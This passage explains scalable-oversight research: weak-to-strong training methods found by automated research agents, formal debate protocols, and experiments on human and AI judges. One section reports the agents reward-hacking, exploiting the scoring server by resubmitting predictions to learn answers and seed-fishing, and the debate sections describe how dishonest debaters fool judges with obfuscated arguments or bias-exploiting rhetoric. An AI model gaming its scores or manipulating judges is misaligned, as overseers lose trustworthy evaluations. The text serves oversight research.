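One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with CCS. It trains a probe on every layer of the student, using each pair of responses in both orders, and keeps the probe from the layer with the lowest loss. This training doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "better", so the method uses the interpretation that agrees with the weak teacher on most examples. This works even if the teacher is often wrong, as long as it is right more often than not and the probe is tracking quality.

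The method then weights each training example by the higher of the probe's and the teacher's confidences if they agree on the label, and by a small fraction of the lower one if they disagree. For example, if the teacher is 70% confident, the probe is 90% confident and the fraction is a tenth, the weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they disagree. The student trains on the teacher's labels for one pass through data sampled according to these weights.

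After that, the labels play no part. An evolution strategy makes small random changes to a limited set of the student's parameters and shifts them towards the changes that score best on 200 unlabelled examples. Let $p$ be the student's probability that the first response is better, and $p'$ the same probability after the two responses swap places. The score for one example is

$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big)\,|2p - 1|$$

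The first factor is higher when the student prefers the same response in both orders, and the second is higher when the student is more confident. With $p = 0.9$ and $p' = 0.2$, the score is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first has $p = p' = 0.9$ and scores $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The method repeats the process 16 times, discards outliers, and averages the remaining results.

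This method relies on a salient direction in the student's activations and on the principle that a sound preference should not depend on the order in which the responses are presented. Farquhar and colleagues' objection applies to both, because a student that always preferred the longer response would also be confident and unaffected by order, so it could score perfectly. Using the weak labels to choose the probe's direction and guide the first stage of training makes that less likely, but the labels would help little if the teacher also favoured long responses.

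### Estimating where the teacher is wrong

Another method, the EM posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It uses expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the unknown correct labels and improving the model used to estimate them.

The method prompts the untrained student for its preference several times, for example with three wordings in both orders, and combines the answers into a prior probability. It then estimates how often the teacher errs, given the teacher's confidence, the strength of the student's preference, how much that preference varies between wordings, and whether the two models agree. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the teacher's label.

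Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher is estimated to pick B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.70$$

The teacher's vote lowers the probability from 80% to 70%, and the student trains on the revised figure. If the teacher were equally likely to pick B in both cases, its vote would leave the probability at 80%. After training, the method re-estimates the teacher's errors and the labels from the student's new predictions, and it does this twice.

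The EM posterior uses the answers the student already gives when prompted, and their consistency across wordings, rather than a direction in its activations. It works only if the student's untrained answers are informative. If the student and teacher make the same mistake, the calculation will increase confidence in the wrong label.

Other methods used the labels more selectively. One kept the half of the labels that best fit the student's representations, partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label, and reached a PGR of 0.75. This resembles Lang and colleagues' explanation, in which correctly labelled neighbours help a student overcome wrong labels.

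### Weaker results on code and on Claude

The researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and code, keeping the design of each method fixed but allowing some settings to change. The best method's PGR of 0.47 on code was about double the human-tuned result but half its score on chat. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Like the EM posterior, this method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate on code.

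Wen, Qiu and colleagues also applied the EM posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses people found helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. By the study's own figures, the EM posterior was well below the best of the agents' methods, although Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of their most effective one. The base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, since they asked only for a single letter, A or B, without letting the model reason first.

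The search also depended on correct labels, because the agents learned which ideas worked from a server that used those labels to score them. Developers would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it transferred, and the results on code and on Sonnet 4 show how uncertain such transfer is.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also reward-hacked. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that wrote them and determined which groups were more often correct.

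Some agents exploited the scoring server. An agent could submit its predictions twice, changing its answer to one question, and learn the correct answer from the change in PGR. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, one agent tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next.

The researchers had anticipated none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them. The agents could still tune their methods to the chat test set because they had unlimited submissions, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new chat data. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence, because the agents did not develop the method on that data.

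A successor project made the target harder to game by using several benchmarks for each problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

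## Debate and decomposition as proof systems

The weak judge in Anthropic's critic training may have been unable to follow a good criticism. Debate theorists study how much such a judge could achieve under better rules. They treat debate as a proof system, in which a powerful party makes a claim and a much weaker one checks it, and try to prove that the judge will reach the right verdict even when the full argument is too long to read.

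### One small debate, move by move

Suppose a program has eight functions, and the question is how many of them can open a network connection. Functions 1, 3, 4 and 7 can, so the correct answer is four. Both debaters know this, but the judge has time to read only one function. One debater, the prover, claims that the answer is three. The other, the challenger, disputes this.

1. The prover has to split its total between the two halves of the program. It says that functions 1–4 include two that open connections and functions 5–8 include one. The judge checks that 2 + 1 = 3.
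2. The challenger knows that functions 1–4 include three, so it disputes that half. The prover now says that there is one in functions 1–2 and one in functions 3–4. The judge checks that 1 + 1 = 2.
3. The challenger disputes functions 3–4. The prover says that function 3 opens a connection and function 4 does not, which adds up to 1.
4. The challenger disputes function 4. The judge reads it, sees that it opens a connection, and rules against the prover.

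The prover could have split its total into three and zero instead, but then its count for functions 5–8 would have been wrong. When parts add up to a false total, at least one part is false, so the challenger can follow the error down to a single function. If the prover had correctly claimed four, it could have answered every challenge truthfully, and the judge would have confirmed its answer by reading the code. Eight functions take three splits and a million take about 20, so the judge's work grows very slowly with the number of functions.

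Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a faster version called cross-examination. The prover writes out every step at once, and the challenger points to one that does not follow from its inputs. They model the calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. For a circuit with $s$ gates,

$$\text{bits the judge reads} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

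The logarithm is the number of bits the challenger needs to identify a gate. The other three bits are the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. With about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits instead of the whole million-entry transcript.

### What debaters with unlimited computation could settle

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the calculation takes.

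That calculation can be enormous, because a computer with only 100 bits of memory can pass through $2^{100}$ different states before repeating one. Without a debate, the judge could decide only NP questions, for which every correct "yes" has a short proof, such as a completed puzzle, that the judge can check quickly. It is harder to prove that a player can force a win in a long board game, because one winning sequence of moves doesn't show what would happen if the opponent played differently.

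Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch how debate can settle a calculation too long for the judge to check in full. The prover claims that a calculation of $2^{100}$ steps ends in "yes", and states what the memory contains halfway through. The challenger says which half contains an error, and the prover then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half. Each round halves the disputed part, so after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

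The judge does not have to read the whole debate. The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* is that, for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of about 20 bits, though this leaves out a constant factor that depends on the problem.

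The judge cannot read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the previous ones, can reach at most $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. So if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, $\ell$ must be at least $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose positions at random would reduce $\ell$ by about three bits at most.

Irving and colleagues also ran a toy experiment on handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels of the image visible, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

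### Amplification and reward modelling have no opponent

Iterated amplification uses a similar tree of questions but works up from the bottom. To count the network connections, a person would ask for the number in each half of the program and add the two answers. Nobody disputes either answer, so a mistake in either one carries into the total that the model is trained to give. A debate examines only one path through the tree, but the model that chooses the path is rewarded for finding a mistake.

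Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides up evaluation. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. To help a person evaluate a long program, one assistant might list its network connections and another might trace which data reach them. The person uses their output to rate whole programs, and a reward model learns from the ratings. A model trained with these rewards can then help people evaluate something harder. If an early assistant misses a certain kind of flaw, that could affect every later stage, because people would rely on that assistant when rating its successors.

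### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the small example, the challenger always knew which half was wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano showed how a dishonest prover could use an obfuscated argument to exploit a challenger that does not know this.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again. Exactly one of the resulting 1,000 steps is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The challenger may know that the claim is false, but if it chooses a path at random, it will reach the wrong step in only one debate out of 1,000 on average. In the others, the judge reads a correct step and rules for the prover. The challenger can't win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a sound argument.

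A judge can be confident in each step of a long argument and still have reason to doubt that every step is right. A judge who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 steps, and treats errors in them as independent, should be only about 37% sure ($0.999^{1000}$) that all of them are right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Barnes took from number theory. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest prover can claim that such a number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that some range does contain one. If the number is 8,051, the challenger soon finds the factors 83 and 97. If it is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, finding a factor would take more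 computation than either debater has.

The PSPACE theorem still holds, because a challenger with unlimited computation would find the factor. Real models have limited computation, and finding a flawed step hidden in an argument can take far more of it than producing the argument. Amplification has the same weakness, since the person combining the answers would see 1,000 plausible steps and no sign of an error.

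Obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's empirical work. In a forum comment, Irving wrote that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, so it is not very reassuring that they did not find it.

### Writing out the argument in full

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. To stop the prover from hiding a flaw, this method requires it to write out the complete argument in steps that people could judge. The challenger can check every step with a reasonable amount of computation, so the human needs to judge only one.

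The drawback is the length of the argument. A prover defending a long program would have to explain how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If an argument has four levels and each claim rests on 90 others, the bottom level has about 66 million claims. Ordinary debate would expand only the few claims that the challenger disputed.

### Estimating instead of searching

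Prover-estimator debate, the method of the 2025 paper, keeps the short debate but changes the opponent's job. The opponent becomes an estimator, which says how likely the subclaims are to be true and does not have to find the false one. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
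2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
3. If the new probabilities imply a different figure for the current claim, the prover gains or loses according to whether it predicted the direction of the change.
4. The prover picks the subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator can treat exactly one step as wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. It then gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 0.999. If the prover leads the judge to a sound step, it has shown that the estimate for that step was off by 0.001. The prover's reward is proportional to this error, so it gets almost nothing from obfuscation.

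A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a correct argument. If all 1,000 steps are right, the estimator can claim that exactly one is wrong, and each of its estimates will again be off by only 0.001. Nothing in the debate distinguishes this case from the previous one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover's success only if its argument is stable.

An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed,

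$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This must hold however the reversals are correlated. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps to be right, $\rho$ is 1,000, because a doubt of 0.001 about each step can make it certain that the conclusion is overturned.

If 60 out of 90 studies found a drug effective, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be flawed to overturn the claim that most studies did. The conclusion is certain to fail only if each favourable study has at least a 25% chance of being flawed, so $\rho$ is 4. Similarly, a prover defending a program would want many tests that together make a serious fault unlikely, so that its case does not depend on any one of them.

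The rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. An honest prover may lose points while the estimator's lies remain consistent. But the estimator must eventually contradict itself or the human, and by then the rewards are large enough for the prover to recover its losses.

A true claim with no stable argument loses under this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting true claims makes the method less useful but does not let false ones through. The problem is likely to be worst for mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a proof checker, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

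The guarantee against dishonest provers is limited in three ways. First, the theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it uses the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find a comparable estimator another way. Second, the upper bound on the estimator's size grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so the bound is practical only for a handful of subclaims at a time. Third, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the prover could still win on some false claims.

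The 2025 version of the proof defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which invalidated its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected this by defining stability in terms of the overall probability of each subclaim.

### How many human judgments a debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The challenger first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

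Suppose the prover claims that 60 of 90 studies favour the drug, when at most 45 do. At least 15 of the 60 subclaims are then false, so a challenger that picks one at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a false one. If the prover had claimed 46 of 90, a single false subclaim would be enough to mislead the judge, and the challenger might have to check all 46 to find it. The challenger would therefore object that this second argument is too sensitive.

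For other kinds of argument, the challenger gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$. The weights must be as small as possible in total, subject to a condition:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1$$

for every set $B$ of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion. In the drug example, each of the 60 favourable studies gets a weight of 1/15 and the rest get zero, for a total of 4. This is the same $\rho$ as in the definition of stability. The challenger picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims form one of the sets $B$, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

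The challenger has to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. In a debate with $d$ levels, it catches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With four levels and $\rho = 4$, that is one in 256. Repeating the debate about 1,200 times would catch the prover 99% of the time, and 1,200 is still far fewer than the 66 million bottom-level claims in the full tree.

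This protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, unlike prover-estimator debate. The challenger can also use the same strategy against every prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, because an estimator's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on the prover it faces.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. In the example with $\rho^d = 256$, a procedure that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 205 judgments if the questions at the bottom are all different.

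This is consistent with the figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, which covers only what the judge reads when the challenger already knows where the error is. Li and colleagues count the judgments that the judge and the challenger need in total. A model that predicts what people would say could presumably supply many of these, so a person would not have to make them all.

### Judges who make mistakes

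All these theorems treat the human's judgment at the end of the debate as correct by definition. If security engineers always pass programs that misuse a well-known encryption library, a debate that narrows to that misuse will end with an engineer passing the program. Debate can bring a fact to the judge's attention, but these proofs don't guarantee a correct result if the judge consistently misreads it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that future protocols should address.

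A reviewer's occasional mistakes also matter, especially in a long review. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a single model, sometimes gets a check wrong, and rejects the claim as soon as any check fails. More checks make a false claim less likely to survive, but they also make the person more likely to reject a true claim by mistake.

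If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim has a 90% chance of passing five checks but only a 67% chance of passing 20. If a false claim passes each check half the time, it has a 3% chance of passing five. In this case five checks might be enough, and 20 would reject many true claims for little benefit.

Several small checks can be better than one large one. In a matrix multiplication example, Zhang and colleagues show that five small random checks can meet targets for both kinds of error, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort cannot. However, they assumed rather than measured how demanding each check would be, and they tested their method only on language models. They also cite a less encouraging 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid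 arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard debate as one component of a wider safety case that has "a lot more holes to fill". People disagree about how likely those holes are to be filled. In August 2026, Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expected "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. A theorem about debate cannot settle this, because someone would still have to train debaters that play well and find judges who answer reliably.

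### Knowledge that does not come in steps

Unlike probing and weak-to-strong training, debate does not depend on the right concept being salient in the model. It could work even if a debater's knowledge were scattered across the network in a form that no probe could read, as long as the debater could use that knowledge to win.

The theorems instead require what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability, which means that a single model can correctly answer every subclaim in the argument, down to questions that a human can judge. This is a stricter standard of knowledge than the one in the vault thought experiment, where the predictor only has to use a fact internally.

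Irving says this requirement is essential because without it, one could easily make any argument look stable by rewriting it algebraically, much as an error-correcting code spreads a message over many symbols. A single wrong step would then affect a large share of the rewritten claims. The rewritten argument would be full of independent evidence, but the prover might not know how to answer the new claims.

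Intuition-like knowledge may fail the same requirement when a model has to defend it in a debate. For example, when given two blog posts, Llama identified the one written by a man about 80% of the time, while people did so 60% of the time, probably because Llama had absorbed many small regularities from its training data.

It might list a thousand features of the writing, each slightly more common among men. That argument could be very stable, since no single feature would matter much. But the judge would have to decide whether each feature was evidence, and someone who is right 60% of the time has little basis for deciding that.

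Alternatively, it could find 90 similar posts by known authors and show that men wrote 60 of them. The judge could check the authors one by one, and $\rho$ would be 4. However, the debaters would first have to agree on what makes two posts similar, and that may depend on intuition as much as the original question does. The theorems also assume that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct conclusion, but a woman may have written this post even if men wrote most of the similar ones.

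Llama could also cite its accuracy of about 80% on posts whose authors are known. This would give the judge a reason to trust it in general, but the judge could not tell whether this answer was one of the mistakes.

Debate is often better suited to security questions. A model might flag a program because it resembles malware in ways the model cannot describe, but if the program does leak files, it contains a routine that leaks them. Training the model to win debates would reward it for searching for that routine. The search may still fail or take far more work than flagging the program did, and the vault counterexample to human judges with AI assistance is based on this possibility.

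## Human and AI judges of stronger debaters

The theorems about debate assume that the judge's final answer is correct, but experiments can test whether real judges are right more often after reading a debate. The results depend on what the judge lacked beforehand.

Debate first did well in reading tests where the debaters could see a story and the judge could not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI models argue for different answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and the humans were more accurate in every format. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could read the story too.

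Kenton and colleagues also tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems where the judge saw the same information as the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Only the second kind of test resembles a gap in ability. A judge who can't see the story may be as capable as the debaters, who only have to quote the right passage. Quoting the relevant lines could also help an engineer who has no time to read a million lines of code, but not one who reads the routine that leaks files and fails to see what it does. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also call hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in ability, because a judge who knows the subject can still fall for a sophisticated lie.

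### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps a judge who can see everything. The judge saw a problem and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

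A proposer solved the problem and argued for its solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer argued without a critic. Neither model had to argue against its own judgment, so this version of consultancy is a stronger baseline than the usual one.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

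$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, $FP$ the times it gave it wrongly, and $FN$ the times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

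| Task | Debaters and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |
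| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge did better under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure.

On the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. This improvement is more useful for training than fewer rejections of correct answers would be, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

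Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and the unaided judge were about equally good at this. All the models, including those in the unsuccessful pairings, were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that difference does not explain why debate helped only some pairings.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the critic's objection themselves. The other two judges did less checking once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony. The same two pairings met neither condition, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis.

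In every successful pairing, the judge's score after reading the critique was within three points of the critic's score, so the judge had learned most of what the critic knew about whether the answer was correct. But a developer could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly. Adding a judge is worthwhile if the critic might lie, and these critics had no incentive to lie.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In debate theory, many rounds narrow a long argument down to a step the judge can check. On these tasks, the critic could often start with such a step, for example an input that makes the program fail or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule. Rebuttals may matter more for questions without such a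 short refutation. Elasky and colleagues also note that rebuttals might be useful training material even if they rarely change a verdict.

### Experts who may change their minds

In Jiang and colleagues' protocol, disagreement resolution, two expert models that disagree identify the crux, the specific claim on which their disagreement depends. Each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

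Their theory explains why letting the experts concede helps a weak judge. As the judge's ability falls towards zero, its choice between two opposing experts approaches a coin flip. Suppose the experts agree on the right answer in 60% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 25%, and disagree in the other 15%. A judge that accepts any agreement and otherwise flips a coin will be right in 67.5% of cases, compared with 50% if the experts never concede.

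The same calculation shows the danger of disagreement resolution, because nearly all its accuracy comes from cases where the models agree and the judge accepts their answer without checking it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models try to find the truth, and say that dishonest models would defeat either protocol. Disagreement resolution therefore helps a judge get more from honest experts, while debate is meant to work even if one side is lying.

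### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues studied debates in which the judge may already believe something false. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten subjects in science and technology. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe the false statement that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, rather than the true one that it concerned restrictions on an existing market. About half of the judges began with the wrong general belief about their subject.

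Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three short turns each. People made 507 decisions across five experiments, so each comparison is based on roughly a hundred. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), but people became more confident.

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants in the debate experiment also started out less accurate than those in the consultancy experiment, so they had more mistakes to correct. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related statement that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy was 58.4%, which could have been due to chance.

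Confident verdicts were more often right. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those from people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, so a developer who trained a model only on confident verdicts would have more accurate labels but would discard most of the data.

The AI judges' results varied widely even when the researchers had not given them a false belief:

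| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges probably knew the facts from their training data, so a debate could teach them little. Carro and colleagues therefore also told judges to hold a false belief. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the instruction told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first part.

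These results fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate can reduce accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters or is the same model. Gemma-3-4B may have been too weak to evaluate Opus 4.5's arguments, and Sonnet 4 too similar to the debaters to benefit. Carro and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and they did not deliberately vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Human judges are hard to place on the same scale because they differ from language models in more than ability.

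### Arguments written to exploit biases

A judge who corrects a false belief after one debate may still be open to manipulation in another. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story, so the test involved hidden information.

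The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias. They used four techniques:

- Anchoring, which gives extra weight to information that the judge saw early on.
- Logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon that sounds expert but adds no evidence.
- Extra length.

They applied each technique to the true side and to the false side, and made two versions of each. With the four ordinary debates, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, and those who chose the real culprit received a small bonus.

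To measure the effect, they fitted the model

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta X$$

where $P$ is the probability that a judge sides with the first speaker. $X$ is 1 if the first speaker used the technique, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither did. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the first speaker would normally win half the time, this means winning about 59% of debates when using a technique and 41% when the opponent uses one. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone.

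The design may exaggerate the problem in two ways. First, the researchers tested every manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The debates they kept were therefore more persuasive than a random sample. Second, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or object to meaningless jargon, although debate is partly meant to expose such tricks.

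Some evidence suggests that exposure would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so another possible explanation is that the stories where it spoke first were easier.

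Honest debaters can use persuasive techniques too, so these techniques do not necessarily favour lies. If both sides used the same techniques equally well, much of the effect might cancel out. Liu and colleagues never let both sides use them in the same debate. They also did not include a consultancy condition, so their study doesn't show whether people are easier to manipulate in a debate than when they hear only one side.

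### Mistakes that a debater can look for

A dishonest debater would gain more from a question that judges reliably get wrong. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers how a debate could allow for such questions when nobody knows which they are. It assumes that people answer at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\text{the human answers } x \text{ wrongly}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

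Here $\mu$ is a distribution of questions, such as those people normally face. The post then lets the challenger choose a rule that marks at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and replace the human's answer to any marked question. To enforce the limit, the judge can freeze a copy of the challenger to act as the rule, then count how many sampled questions it marks.

Suppose the engineers always overlook misuse of the encryption library, and questions about that library make up less than 1% of ordinary security questions. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the challenger can mark all of these questions. A prover that claims the program is safe must then argue without relying on the engineers' opinion of the library. If both debaters had unlimited computation, the prover would win exactly when it had an argument that held no matter which 1% of the answers were wrong.

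The difficulty is choosing $\mu$, because debaters trained to win may steer towards questions that people rarely face. If half of all debates ended at the encryption library, engineers who misjudge 1% of ordinary questions could misjudge half of the questions that decide debates. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters reach, but they can't assume that people rarely misjudge those questions.

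A commenter raises the opposite problem, that an honest prover could lose. The questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny share of all questions, so the challenger could use its allowance to overrule every answer that supports the claim. Another commenter asks how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers. The reply suggests spending more on expert judgments for some questions, or raising $\varepsilon$ until the method stops being useful and then lowering it a little.

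### Adding more judges

Another response is to use several judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a dishonest debater can win by "judge hacking", or exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

The case for juries depends on their members making different mistakes. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 71% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because the question involves a common misconception, voting lowers accuracy to 29%.

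In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, group votes were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. When more confident judges had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers produced the votes by regrouping people's individual verdicts, which were already 61.3% accurate. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the debate, and discussing it afterwards added no measurable accuracy.

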